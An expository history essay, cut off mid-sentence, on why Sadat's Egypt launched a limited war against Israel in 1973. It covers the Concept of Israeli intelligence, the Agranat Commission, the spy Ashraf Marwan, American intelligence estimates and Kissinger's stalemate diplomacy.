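# Sadat's limited war of 1973: why a weaker Egypt attacked Israel to break a stalemate

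## Egypt and Israel between the wars of 1967 and 1973

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel simultaneously, Egypt across the Suez Canal and Syria on the Golan Heights. Israelis call the war the Yom Kippur War, after the Jewish fast day on which it began, and Egyptians call it the October War. It lasted less than three weeks, and Israel's army finished it on the offensive. Yet in March 1979 Egypt signed a treaty that returned all of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had gone to war to win a small success on the east bank of the canal, enough to restart diplomacy over the Sinai. He did not expect to defeat the Israeli army.

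In strategic theory, deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A government considering an attack compares the likely result with the status quo, the situation that continues if nobody attacks. For Egypt after 1967, the status quo was a ceasefire that left Israel occupying the Sinai, so Egypt had to weigh the expected losses of a war against the continued loss of its own land.

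### The war of June 1967

In late May 1967 Gamal Abdel Nasser, then president of Egypt, closed the Strait of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port, to Israeli ships. Israel's first war plan was to seize the Gaza Strip and the north-eastern corner of the Sinai, then trade them for a reopened strait. Moshe Dayan, who became defence minister on 1 June, rejected this plan and aimed instead to destroy the Egyptian army. He had commanded the Israeli army in 1956, when it overran the Sinai in league with Britain and France. American pressure then forced it to withdraw, and Nasser emerged from a military defeat as a hero of the Arab world.

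The Six-Day War began on 5 June with an Israeli air strike that caught 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground. Israeli troops reached the Suez Canal on the fourth day. Gawrych's history *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (US Army Combat Studies Institute, 1996) puts Egypt's losses at about 85 per cent of its air force and 80 per cent of its ground equipment, and its casualties at more than 10,000. Israel had 983 dead across all fronts.

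Israel took the Sinai and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank with East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. The new territory covered 26,476 square miles and, according to Gawrych, increased Israel's size fourfold. Nearly nine-tenths of it was the Sinai. The peninsula had oil, and the wells at Abu Rudeis soon met more than half of Israel's needs. It also put a broad desert between the Egyptian army and Israel's towns.

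In *Deterrence Theory*, a study of the Egyptian-Israeli rivalry written for the US National Defense University, Lieberman (1995) writes that the Israeli government meant to exchange most of the Sinai for a peace treaty negotiated face to face. He says Israel offered this trade a week after the war, on condition that the Sinai stayed demilitarised. It is doubtful whether Cairo ever received the offer as a formal proposal, and Nasser would probably have refused it anyway. He saw a treaty signed straight after such a defeat as surrender, and a separate bargain over the Sinai would have left the West Bank and Jerusalem in Israeli hands and damaged his standing among the Arab states. In September 1967 the Arab governments meeting at Khartoum declared that they would not make peace with Israel, recognise it or negotiate with it.

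### The canal as a front line

On the Egyptian front the ceasefire line ran along the Suez Canal, with Egyptian troops on the west bank and Israeli troops on the east. The canal was 180 to 220 metres wide and 16 to 20 metres deep, with concrete walls at the edges. Dayan called it "one of the best anti-tank ditches in the world". In 1968 and 1969 Israel added the Bar-Lev Line, a chain of forts and sand ramparts on its own bank. To retake any of the Sinai, the Egyptian army would have to begin with an amphibious assault and then get its tanks across.

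The line also lay much closer to Egyptian homes than to Israeli ones. Ismailia and Suez City were within range of Israeli guns, and by October 1967, according to Lieberman, 350,000 civilians, about 70 per cent of the canal zone's people, had left. The canal stayed shut, which cost Egypt its toll income. Nasser had hoped that Western Europe, which shipped oil through the canal, would press Washington to get it reopened, but the Europeans found other routes.

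### The War of Attrition

Nasser could not retake the Sinai in a general war, would not sign a treaty to get it back, and saw no sign that the Americans would push Israel out as they had after 1956. He turned to a war of attrition, which aimed to wear Israel down through repeated losses. The name "War of Attrition" refers to the fighting along the Suez Canal in 1969–70, though there were earlier bursts of fighting.

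Nasser had plausible reasons for fighting a war of attrition. Egypt was fighting for its own territory, and he doubted that Israelis would go on dying for land their country expected to return one day as part of a deal. He told a group of Western journalists that a nation whose newspapers print photographs of the previous day's casualties cannot win a war of attrition. Egypt also had more artillery near the canal, with over 500 pieces early in 1969 against two Israeli brigades with a small number of guns. Israel, a country of about three million people, could not keep its reserves mobilised for months to close the gap. Nasser was also counting on American fear of a clash with the Soviet Union, which armed Egypt. If the fighting threatened to cause one, the United States might press Israel to withdraw in order to end it.

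Egypt shelled Israeli positions in September 1967 and sank the destroyer *Eilat* in October. Israel responded by hitting oil refineries, and the front was quiet for a year. When Egypt resumed shelling with massed artillery in September 1968, Israel struck bridges and power installations deep inside the country, and Egypt stopped for four months to protect such targets with guards and early-warning posts. In March 1969 Egypt began the long campaign known as the War of Attrition. Israel had too few guns to match Egypt's shelling, so it used its air force as artillery, first along the canal and then, from January 1970, against the Egyptian heartland. The bombing showed that Nasser's air defences could not protect Egypt's cities.

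Nasser flew secretly to Moscow and, in Lieberman's account, told the Soviet leaders that without help he would resign in favour of a pro-American successor. From March 1970 Soviet crews manned Egyptian missile sites and Soviet pilots flew Egyptian aircraft. On 30 July Israeli pilots shot down four of the Soviet-flown planes. In August American mediation produced a three-month ceasefire, which Egypt used to move anti-aircraft missiles up to the canal. By Gawrych's figures, more than 400 Israelis had been killed and 1,100 wounded in the fighting. Estimates of Egyptian deaths, military and civilian, range from just under 3,000 to 10,000.

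The ceasefire terms were a defeat for Nasser's strategy. He had consistently refused any ceasefire that did not commit Israel to withdraw, but now he accepted one without that commitment. To win Israel's consent, President Richard Nixon had promised that no Israeli soldier would have to leave the occupied territories before there was a peace agreement that Israel accepted. Nasser had relied on superpower involvement, but it also worked against him, because once Soviet crews were at risk, both Moscow and Washington wanted the fighting to end.

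Scholars disagree about how foolish the attempt was. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein, whose work Lieberman sets out to rebut, attributes it to wishful thinking. She argues that Egypt's leaders could bear neither the status quo nor a general war, so they persuaded themselves that Israel would take heavy casualties without hitting back hard. Lieberman replies persuasively that Egypt emptied the canal cities and fortified its interior before March 1969, which suggests that it expected a strong response. But he concedes that the Egyptians did not foresee how easily Israeli aircraft would reach the interior, and those aircraft decided the outcome.

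Attrition no longer offered Egypt a way to regain the Sinai, and few in Cairo wanted to try it again. Israel had shown that it would accept losses to hold land it did not intend to keep. It had also shown that it could hurt Egypt more than Egypt could hurt it, even in a static war that should have favoured Egypt, which had more men and guns. Egyptian commanders expected a second round of shelling to provoke a general war. Lieberman infers that Israel would probably not have tolerated another such contest while Soviet crews shielded Egypt, and would more likely have attacked the air defences themselves.

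### The people who made the decisions

Nasser died of a heart attack on 28 September 1970, weeks after the ceasefire. The main figures in what followed were these:

- Anwar Sadat, Nasser's successor as president of Egypt, whom most officials in Washington took for a stopgap.
- Ahmad Ismail Ali, a cautious general and former intelligence chief, Egypt's war minister and commander-in-chief from October 1972.
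- Saad el-Shazly, chief of the Egyptian general staff and one of the few senior officers who favoured a limited attack early on.
- Hafez Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser and his envoy to the Americans (a different man from the war minister).
- Hafez al-Assad, president of Syria, who by April 1973 had agreed to fight alongside Egypt.
- Golda Meir, prime minister of Israel since early 1969.
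- Moshe Dayan, still defence minister in 1973, with the prestige of 1967 behind him.
- Eli Zeira, the general in charge of Israeli military intelligence, whose branch had the job of warning of an attack.
- Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and, from September 1973, also his secretary of state.

### What "weaker" meant in 1973

By number of weapons, Egypt was the stronger side. The Soviet Union had replaced most of the equipment lost in 1967 within about a year and kept delivering more. Lieberman gives the ratio of Arab to Israeli forces before the 1967 war as 1.47 to 1 in aircraft, 1.71 to 1 in tanks and 1.09 to 1 in men. Before the 1973 war, the ratios were 2.54, 2.8 and 2.16 to 1. Even so, the governments in the region and both superpowers doubted that Egypt and Syria could fight Israel successfully.

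The details for Egypt and Israel alone come from Gawrych. His count of Israeli aircraft dates from the summer of 1972, and the totals below for Egyptian aircraft and tanks are sums of the types and formations he lists.

| | Egypt | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 550 | 432 |
| Principal types | 200 MiG-17, 160 MiG-21, 130 Su-7, 60 MiG-19 | 150 Skyhawk, 140 Phantom, 50 Mirage |
| Flying hours per pilot each year | about 70 | about 200 |
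| Air force personnel | 23,000 | 17,000 |
| Tanks | 1,600, of which 1,020 for the canal crossing | just over 300 in the Sinai under the standing defence plan |

Egypt's own commanders regarded the air force as the weak link in their armed forces. Egyptian pilots flew seventy hours a year, and controllers on the ground directed their moves. Israeli pilots flew nearly three times as much and trained to act on their own initiative. They also had better electronics and air-to-air missiles. More than a third of Egypt's aircraft were MiG-17s, a design from the early 1950s, and the Soviet Union declined to supply the newer MiG-23 fighter or the Tu-22 bomber.

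The 300-odd Israeli tanks in the Sinai were only the regular garrison. Israel owned roughly 1,700 in all, by the usual estimates, but it had to cover two fronts, and most of the tanks could not go into action until reservists arrived to crew them. Once they did, Israel could put a force into the desert that was as large as Egypt's and more skilled. In 1967 its crews had proved much better at firing and manoeuvring on the move, and its junior commanders much better at making their own decisions. But for the first day or so of a surprise attack, Egypt would have more than three times as many tanks as Israel on that front.

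Egypt had plenty of soldiers and weapons, and its infantry fought well from prepared positions, but it could not win control of the air. Without that, it could not expect to win a battle of movement in open desert, which retaking the Sinai by force would have required. Nor could it bomb Israel's cities as Israel had bombed the Egyptian interior in 1970.

### Timeline, June 1967 to March 1979

- 5–10 June 1967: Israel defeats Egypt, Jordan and Syria and occupies the Sinai up to the canal.
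- September 1967: The Arab summit at Khartoum rules out peace, recognition and negotiation.
- March 1969: Nasser launches the War of Attrition.
- January 1970: Israel begins bombing the Egyptian heartland.
- August 1970: A ceasefire ends the fighting along the canal.
- 28 September 1970: Nasser dies and Sadat takes over.
- February 1971: Sadat makes public offers of a settlement, without result.
- July 1972: Sadat expels the Soviet military advisers.
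- 24 October 1972: Sadat clashes with his senior commanders over a limited war, dismisses the war minister and appoints Ahmad Ismail Ali.
- February 1973: Hafez Ismail visits Washington.
- 6 October 1973: Egypt and Syria attack.
- 22–25 October 1973: A first ceasefire breaks down and a second one holds.
- January 1974: Egypt and Israel sign a first agreement to separate their forces.
- September 1975: A second agreement moves the Israeli line further east.
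- November 1977: Sadat flies to Jerusalem and addresses the Israeli parliament.
- September 1978: Egypt and Israel agree on a framework for peace at Camp David, in the United States.
- 26 March 1979: The two countries sign a peace treaty under which Israel returns the Sinai.

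## Why Egypt was expected not to attack

Israeli and American officials knew that Egypt wanted the Sinai back and had a large army behind the canal. Most of them still thought an attack unlikely. Few of them spelled out their reasoning in full, but it comes to this:

1. A state attacks only if it expects an attack to leave it better off than the status quo.
2. Egypt would lose a war against Israel.
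3. A lost war brings no gain worth its cost.
4. Egypt could bear the status quo.
5. So Egypt would not attack.

Almost everyone, including Sadat, accepted that Egypt would lose. Gawrych explains that Israel won in 1967 through better intelligence, a better air force and better armoured troops. An army seemed unlikely to start a conventional war against an opponent ahead in all three. The claims that Egypt had nothing to gain from a losing war and that it could tolerate the status quo were much weaker. A state can lose on the battlefield and still get something it wants in the negotiations afterwards. It can also find the existing situation so bad that a war with poor odds looks better than waiting.

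### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on those two claims. Count the status quo as 0 for Egypt. In an all-out war to retake the Sinai, suppose that Egypt has a 5 per cent chance of winning, worth +100, and a 95 per cent chance of losing, worth −80. The expected value is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−80) = −71

and Egypt stays put.

Now suppose that Egypt fights only for a strip of the east bank, in the hope of restarting talks. Let *q* be the chance that talks restart, which is worth +50, and let failure be worth −30. The expected value is

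50*q* − 30(1 − *q*) = 80*q* − 30

which is above 0 when *q* exceeds 0.375. If the status quo is itself painful, say −10, the attack only has to beat −10, and it pays when *q* exceeds 0.25.

The Egyptian army is no stronger in this calculation. The gain fell from 100 to 50, the loss from failure from 80 to 30, and the value of the status quo from 0 to −10. The probability is now that of reopening talks instead of winning in battle. All-out war is still a terrible choice, with an expected value of −71. An observer who considers only all-out war will correctly predict that Egypt won't start one, but will be surprised by a limited attack.

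The most doubtful of these figures is the small loss from failure, because Israel might refuse to keep the war small. If Egypt lost the full 80 when it failed, *q* would have to exceed about 0.62 for an attack to be worthwhile with a status quo of 0, or 0.54 with a status quo of −10. Israeli leaders did intend to answer a small attack with a large one, and they expected Egypt to know it.

### The Concept

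Israeli military intelligence had a more specific version of the argument, which Israelis later called the Concept. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, the Concept held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and above all to paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields. It also held that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. On this reasoning, even a large Syrian build-up did not point to war as long as Egypt lacked that air power.

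The condition about aircraft made sense after the Israeli air strike of June 1967, and it also came from Egyptian documents. A former researcher in Israeli military intelligence, writing for the Israeli think tank ICGS, says that in 1971 a spy in Cairo, Ashraf Marwan, supplied a plan for an advance to the Sinai passes and minutes of Sadat's meetings with Soviet leaders. These papers showed that Egypt did not think it could fight until Moscow supplied enough MiG-23s to hit Israeli air bases, and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing the Egyptian interior. In 2023 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, published more material from Sadat's 1971 Moscow talks in a book of its own documents, The Jerusalem Post reported.

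The Concept began as a report of what Egypt's leaders were telling their arms supplier. That is good but imperfect evidence, since a government asking for weapons has a strong incentive to insist that it can't fight without them.

Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, separates the assumption about aircraft from a looser belief that the Israeli army's strength was deterring Egypt and Syria anyway. An analyst can watch for the arrival of MiG-23s, but has no specific event to look for if he only believes that the enemy is afraid.

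Records published since 2023 suggest that this looser belief largely explains why Israel did not expect an attack. Zaki Shalom's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (INSS, 2024) examines a speech that Dayan gave to senior defence officials on 17 July 1973. Though he was defence minister, Dayan said little about the military balance. He argued that Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid war, that the Arab states were quarrelling, and that the eastern front meant to join Syria, Iraq and Jordan no longer existed. He called Sadat "a very weak leader" and said ordinary Egyptians had grown apathetic after too many promises. He thought some Egyptian units might open fire along the canal, but he saw no planned, general war on the horizon and said that if one came, "I'll make another speech and explain why it happened."

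Israeli intelligence had long held a low opinion of Sadat. In October 1970 Aharon Yariv, Zeira's predecessor, told a parliamentary committee that Sadat was colourless and weak. In January 1971 military intelligence gave a sample of Sadat's handwriting to a graphologist, who concluded that he did not stick to his goals.

All of this was an argument that Egypt would accept the status quo because it lacked the energy and leadership to do anything else. That is a poor inference, because a weak ruler with a frustrated public may have less freedom to wait than a strong one.

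### The promise of a warning

Israel could safely rely on the Concept only if it had enough warning to call up its reservists should the Concept prove wrong. According to the Agranat Commission, Zeira assured the army that he could warn of an all-out attack early enough for an orderly call-up, which histories of the war usually take to mean 48 hours ahead. The army based its defence plans on this assurance and prepared no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold off surprise attacks on both fronts by themselves.

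Zeira, who died in 2025, rejected this account. *Declassified* (Gross, 2020) describes letters in which he told the commission that on 18 April 1973 he had promised Meir to detect preparations for war, but had never promised to know the enemy's intentions. The distinction is fair but does little to defend him, because by early October Egypt's preparations were in plain view and his branch explained them as an exercise.

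### The false alarms of December 1972 and May 1973

In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Meir called in her defence chiefs on 1 December and her cabinet two days later. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises the minutes, which show that Israel's leaders were more divided than later accounts of the Concept suggest.

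Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal "close to zero" and thought even a new war of attrition very unlikely. He told the cabinet that it would be illogical for Egypt to open fire, though he added that logic did not always work in the region. David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway. He also correctly identified Egypt's motive for fighting, which was that the stalemate might otherwise continue. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, doubted that Egypt would attempt a big campaign and expected "a small war" in coordination with Syria. Dayan agreed with Zeira's logic but pointed out that it offered Egypt no way out of its problems, so Egypt might open fire at any time. Several ministers warned against relying so heavily on logic, and Meir said that an attack "isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

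These Israelis understood why Egypt might want a war it could not win, but they misjudged what the war would look like. They took a small war to mean shelling, helicopter raids and local incidents, and they relied on heavy retaliation to deal with it. Dayan spoke of hitting both Egypt and Syria hard and seizing Port Fuad, at the northern end of the canal. Within weeks, news came that Sadat had dropped the plan for the time being.

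The second alarm followed in spring. On 24 April 1973, according to minutes that The Jerusalem Post describes, Zeira told Meir and other ministers of warnings that Egypt and Syria might start a war within the next month. He thought war in May very unlikely because Egypt knew it was the weaker side. INSS reports that he also told the ministers that Moscow kept telling the Arabs a war would be a disaster. But at a General Staff meeting eight days earlier, a speaker who was probably Zeira had said that the Egyptians would fight if they decided to, whatever the Russians told them.

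The army went on alert under the code name Blue-White, and no attack came. Zeira had been right, and his judgement carried more weight afterwards. But the absence of an attack in May was weak evidence for the Concept, because Egypt would have held back whether it was deterred or was planning to attack but not yet ready.

### Ashraf Marwan

Marwan was Nasser's son-in-law and a close aide to Sadat. In 1970 he telephoned the Israeli embassy in London and offered to spy. Mosaic's *Could an Egyptian Spy's Warning Have Averted the Yom Kippur War?* (2016) describes how he repeatedly warned through 1972 and 1973 that Sadat was determined to go to war. But the dates he gave kept changing, and according to ICGS he had no documents to back them. In mid-September 1973 he said the attack would come at the end of the year.

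Late on 4 October he asked for an urgent meeting to discuss "chemicals", the agreed code for war according to Ynetnews' *Tales of an angel*. Zamir flew to London and met him just before midnight on 5 October. The telegram that followed, translated in full in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, put the chance of an attack on 6 October at 99 per cent. According to the telegram, Egypt and Syria would strike together "towards evening". The Egyptians would bridge the canal and try to take and hold ground to a depth of about ten kilometres, without trying to reach the Sinai passes in the first stage.

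Zamir asked Marwan about the logic of starting a war at that point, and Marwan agreed that it made no sense. But when Zamir said a war would spoil Egypt's chances of an understanding with Kissinger, Marwan replied that nobody in Egypt expected anything from political contacts. Egypt therefore had little to lose diplomatically by attacking, which the Israeli estimates had missed.

Israelis still argue about which side Marwan was on. The case against him is that he said nothing during the last two weeks of September, when Sadat was telling his top councils that war was close, and that his eventual warning gave the wrong hour and came too late to prevent the crossing. Shlomo Gazit, who took over military intelligence after the war, believed that Egypt had planted him. The historian Ahron Bregman agrees. In 2025 the journalist Ronen Bergman reached the same conclusion in the newspaper Yedioth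 Ahronoth, using unpublished intelligence files. According to Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, he found that from late August Marwan had attended meetings at which Sadat and Assad set the date. The Mossad called the findings baseless. The peer-reviewed article *A Question of Loyalty* had earlier examined the arguments that Marwan was a double agent and judged them groundless.

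The telegram is hard to reconcile with a plan to protect the surprise. In it, Marwan revealed how far the Egyptians planned to advance and the pattern of their bridges. He also suggested that Israel might stop the war by announcing on the radio that it knew the plan, which is odd advice from a man who wanted the attack to succeed. He may have given the wrong hour innocently, since the telegram places him in Libya on 3 October, the day Egypt's war minister was in Damascus making the final arrangements. The long silence in September is harder to excuse, and ICGS argues that the accurate reports were needed to make him credible.

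Whether he was a double agent does not matter much for the Concept, because even ICGS, which thinks he probably was one, accepts that the documents he began to supply in December 1970 were authentic. Whoever he was working for, the Israelis learned from him what Egypt's leaders were saying in 1971, and their mistake was to keep relying on it in 1973.

### The last days and the Agranat Commission

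Israel also had warnings that did not depend on Marwan. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that on 1 and 3 October a lieutenant in Southern Command's intelligence section gave his superior papers on Egypt's preparations for war, to no effect. On 5 October Zeira told the General Staff that the chance of war was "lower than low". At 4.45 that afternoon his branch received a message that Soviet advisers and families were leaving Syria because Syria and Egypt intended to attack. Gross reports that the branch held it back for more than ten hours. Zeira later said he could not remember ordering the delay, and suggested that the message had seemed to add nothing to the existing assessment.

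Marwan's warning finally changed the estimate. A telephone call woke Meir at 3.50 on the morning of 6 October, and at 8.05 she met her commanders. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes how Elazar asked for a large call-up and a preemptive air strike on Syria, while Dayan wanted a smaller call-up and no strike. Meir approved the large call-up but refused the strike, because she expected to need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. "So they did surprise us, after all," she said when the sirens sounded at two in the afternoon, while her ministers were preparing for an attack at six.

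The Agranat Commission's interim report, published on 1 April 1974, gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: stubborn attachment to the Concept, which it said had become obsolete in practice; Zeira's promise of a warning, for which he had no grounds; and the misreading of the many reports that arrived in the final days before the war. Analysts had explained an unprecedented concentration of troops as a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. The commission also criticised the government's reliance on military intelligence alone to assess reports, which left ministers without a second opinion.

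The Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira, his head of research Arye Shalev, and Elazar, who it said should have asked for a partial call-up a week before the war. It found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received, and it praised Meir for ordering the mobilisation. Many Israelis thought this far too kind to the politicians, and Meir's government fell.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* traces the idea that a single concept caused the surprise to the commission's five members, who were looking for an explanation after the event. The two-part doctrine they described oversimplifies the thinking in the minutes of December 1972, which was a mixture of doubts, prejudices and sensible guesses.

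### The American estimates

American analysts made much the same forecast, though their own reporting included a reason Egypt might attack. Cohen and Davis, in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, a paper hosted on the CIA's website, note that by May 1973 the agency had credible reports that Sadat was serious about war. A National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the American agencies, had reported his belief that fighting would draw the United States and the Soviet Union more actively into a settlement, which Egypt could hope for even without winning.

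The analysts nevertheless kept judging the likelihood of war by Egypt's chances on the battlefield. In its weekly summary of 11 May, the CIA described moves that looked like preparations for war, but called Egypt's military options "poor at best" and warned that a failed attack might bring Sadat down. In a bulletin on 6 October, the day of the attack, the CIA listed the Soviet evacuations, the guns and tanks massing on the canal, and a mobilisation more realistic than in any earlier exercise. It still concluded that starting a war made little sense for Sadat and would be "suicidal" for Assad's government.

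The CIA's later post-mortem, which Cohen and Davis quote, partly blamed trust in Israeli reporting. Israeli analysis had led the Americans to look mainly for political signs that the Arabs wanted a non-violent solution. Kissinger complained more sharply that Israel had an interest in playing down Arab threats, because Washington might use the danger of war to press it for concessions. Either way, the two countries' estimates were not independent, yet each government took comfort when they matched.

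Kissinger also contributed to the failure. He believed that no Arab army would attack while Israel was superior, and that the Arabs would eventually have to come to Washington for a settlement. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and his foreign minister warned him in May and June 1973 that war was coming, but he did not pass the warnings on to the intelligence agencies. Cohen and Davis think the CIA would almost certainly have reassessed if he had. That seems optimistic, given how much evidence the agency had already explained away.

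Cohen and Davis blame deterrence theory for the whole failure. But they describe the theory as weighing what an attacker would gain and lose, and they show that officials skipped this step and asked only who would win. Their own definition of deterrence, perceived capability multiplied by perceived intention, is similarly incomplete. Israel scored high on both in 1973, but the formula omits what the other side would lose by waiting.

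### How reasonable was the Concept?

Israeli intelligence can reasonably defend its assessment, because until late 1972 the Concept fairly summarised what Egypt's own generals believed. They thought they needed long-range aircraft and planned for an advance to the passes, and most of them opposed a smaller war. Zeira inherited an assessment based on good documents. ICGS cites an officer from the Egypt desk who said that Israel did not know in advance about the reduced plan Egypt adopted in 1972, although other accounts differ.

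The defence works for 1971 and most of 1972. It gets much weaker after 24 October 1972, when Sadat overruled his commanders and dismissed the war minister. Israel knew about the dismissal, and by December its officials were counting it among the signs of war. The Concept rested on the opinions of Egypt's generals, and Sadat had just replaced the most senior of them. Someone should have asked whether the old conditions still applied. They did not, because Sadat attacked even though, according to Marwan's telegram, Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and its pilots were still training on the MiG-23 in the Soviet Union.

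Israeli analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers. Egypt needed these for a deep advance into the Sinai, but it could cross the canal and stop without them. The analysts discussed a general war, which Egypt could not win, and raids or shelling, which Israel could punish. Hardly anyone considered that Egypt might send most of its army across the canal to take a strip ten kilometres deep.

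## Why Sadat thought waiting was worse than fighting

The stalemate that Egyptians called "no war, no peace" drained Egypt but suited Israel, so Sadat had little reason to think Israel would end it. Yet Israeli and American forecasters assumed that Egypt could live with the ceasefire.

### What "no war, no peace" cost Egypt

Before 1967 the canal earned Egypt more than $200 million a year in tolls, most of it in foreign currency. At Khartoum, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya agreed to replace the lost income with yearly payments, so Egypt's budget depended on three governments that could stop paying. Egypt also needed Arab money for weapons. According to MAntee (1995), in *The Statesmanship of Anwar el Sadat*, a US National War College essay that draws on Sadat's memoirs, Libya gave more than a billion dollars, which Egypt spent on Soviet arms. Sadat took the money even though he was often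 on bad terms with the Libyans.

Egypt had kept a huge conscript army in uniform since 1967 without either fighting or sending the men home. In *Why This War…*, Divine (1976) draws partly on her stay in Cairo in the summer of 1973, when medical students told her they feared being drafted and never practising medicine. She also heard a lot of talk about shortages, and a joke that renamed the National Transportation Company the National Killing Company because of its safety record.

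Meanwhile Israel prospered. Gawrych reports that its economy grew by 13 per cent in 1968 and 9 per cent in 1970, and that the number of tourists nearly doubled between 1967 and 1970. Some Israelis urged their government to seek reconciliation with the Arabs, but this never became an urgent national debate, and no foreign government pressed hard for a settlement. Israel was also moving civilians into the occupied territories, which would probably make the land harder to recover.

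Sadat's own position was also weak. *The Foreign Policy of Anwar Sadat* (Kassem, 2010) describes how rivals in Nasser's circle let him become president because they thought they could manipulate him. Nasser had called him "Major Yes Yes". Sadat inherited Nasser's slogan that only force could return what force had taken, and each month without fighting on the canal made it less credible. Israel's occupation of Egyptian territory also undermined Egypt's claim to lead the Arab world.

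### The offers of February 1971

Sadat's first decision about the canal was whether to renew the ceasefire due to expire on 5 November 1970. His rivals wanted to resume the fighting. Sadat could also have let the ceasefire lapse without firing, but Kassem points out that this would have given Israel quiet without earning Egypt any credit. He extended it for three months, and on 30 November he said he would renew it again only if there was a definite timetable for Israeli withdrawal.

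On 4 February 1971 Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that if Israel pulled its troops part of the way back from the Suez Canal, as a first step towards full withdrawal, Egypt would clear the waterway and reopen it to shipping. Four days later Gunnar Jarring, the United Nations envoy, asked Egypt to promise a peace agreement and Israel to promise to withdraw to the old international border. Egypt replied on 15 February that it was ready to make a peace agreement with Israel if Israel left the Sinai and the Gaza Strip and met other conditions, including a settlement for the Palestinian refugees. No Egyptian government had offered this before. Israel welcomed the readiness to make peace, but answered that it would not withdraw to the lines of 4 June 1967.

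American diplomats spent much of the year on the canal proposal. Sadat wanted to station Egyptian troops on the east bank and to link the first Israeli withdrawal to a complete one. Israel refused both, and the talks gradually ended without an agreement.

Kassem argues that Sadat's early policy was much closer to Nasser's than most people think. That is true of territory, since both men insisted on getting all of it back. But Nasser had offered only to end the state of war and rejected a full peace treaty. Sadat dropped Nasser's objection to a treaty within five months of taking office and got nothing for it. In a briefing paper for Nixon dated 23 February 1973, published as *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger wrote that Sadat felt he had made two major concessions, the public offer of peace and the canal proposal, which he had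 put forward against his advisers' counsel. Sadat believed that Israel had rebuffed both and that the United States had backed down when Israel objected.

### The "year of decision" and Kissinger's use for a stalemate

Sadat had announced that 1971 would be the "year of decision", for war or for peace, but the year ended with neither. In January 1972 he blamed the delay on the war between India and Pakistan, and students rioted.

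In December 1971, the month the deadline ran out, the American government secretly agreed to leave things as they were. The Israeli historian Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, describes the understandings Meir reached with Nixon and Kissinger in Washington. The Americans would drop the peace plan of William Rogers, the secretary of state, which called for Israel to withdraw from the land it took in 1967, and would keep supplying Israel with Phantom and Skyhawk aircraft. The State Department would go on holding talks for what Nixon called the "appearance" of negotiations. Nixon and Kissinger then agreed not to tell Rogers about these understandings.

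Kissinger had a strategic reason for wanting delay. If Washington brokered a settlement while Soviet forces were still in Egypt, Moscow would join the negotiations as Egypt's representative and share the credit. If the stalemate continued, Egypt would eventually give up on the Soviet alliance and turn to Washington, and Kissinger would mediate alone. Kipnis shows that Kissinger did not support Israel's territorial claims. He favoured the old international border with at most "tiny changes", and meant to restore Egyptian sovereignty once the Soviets were out of Egypt.

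The plan depended on Egypt being unable to break the deadlock on its own. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* quotes the diplomat and historian Martin Indyk, who found that Kissinger regarded Sadat as a "buffoon". Indyk calls Kissinger's confidence "a failure of imagination".

### The Moscow summit and the Soviet advisers

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev met in Moscow to reduce the tension between their countries, a policy known as détente. Their joint communiqué called only for "military relaxation" in the Middle East. That was reasonable for two governments that did not want to be dragged into a war, but it would have left Israel in the Sinai. According to Kissinger's account, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Sadat told him after the 1973 war that the bland wording had removed his last doubts that the Soviet Union valued its relations with Washington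 above its support for Egypt.

In July 1972 Sadat ordered the Soviet military advisers out of Egypt. MAntee traces the decision to a message from Moscow that did not mention the weapons Sadat had asked for. Sadat gave the Soviets a week to sell him the equipment they kept in Egypt, including four MiG-25s, or take it home, and they took it home. But he let their Mediterranean fleet keep using Egyptian ports for another five years, and he went on buying Soviet arms.

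The expulsion gave Egypt more freedom to prepare an attack. Kassem explains that while Soviet forces were so deeply involved in its defence, Egypt could not plan or launch a large attack without Soviet knowledge and consent. Most foreign observers missed this advantage and saw only that Egypt was sending away its best air-defence crews.

The expulsion was also what Kissinger had been waiting for, and Sadat had asked for nothing in return. Even so, the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American records of 1973 says it had no immediate effect on the stalemate. Nixon faced an election in November and was still trying to end the Vietnam War. Kissinger later admitted that he had not properly appreciated the expulsion. Seven months passed before Kissinger met Sadat's envoy, and in the meantime Sadat overruled his generals and ordered preparations for a limited war.

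### Hafez Ismail's secret talks

In a briefing paper of 23 February 1973, Kissinger gave Nixon three choices: stand back, revive the canal proposal of 1971, or work privately on the framework of a full settlement. Kissinger wrote that it was hard to argue that another few months' delay would be disastrous for American interests, though he warned of renewed fighting and of Arab pressure through oil. Nixon wrote in the margin: "I totally disagree. This thing is getting ready to blow." He chose the private talks, while the State Department continued its public efforts.

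Nixon received Ismail that day for a little over an hour, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log*. On 25 and 26 February Ismail met Kissinger secretly in Armonk, outside New York City. He proposed that Egypt and the United States agree on the principles of a settlement by September, and that Egypt and Israel then work out the details with American mediation. He made two suggestions that interested Kissinger:

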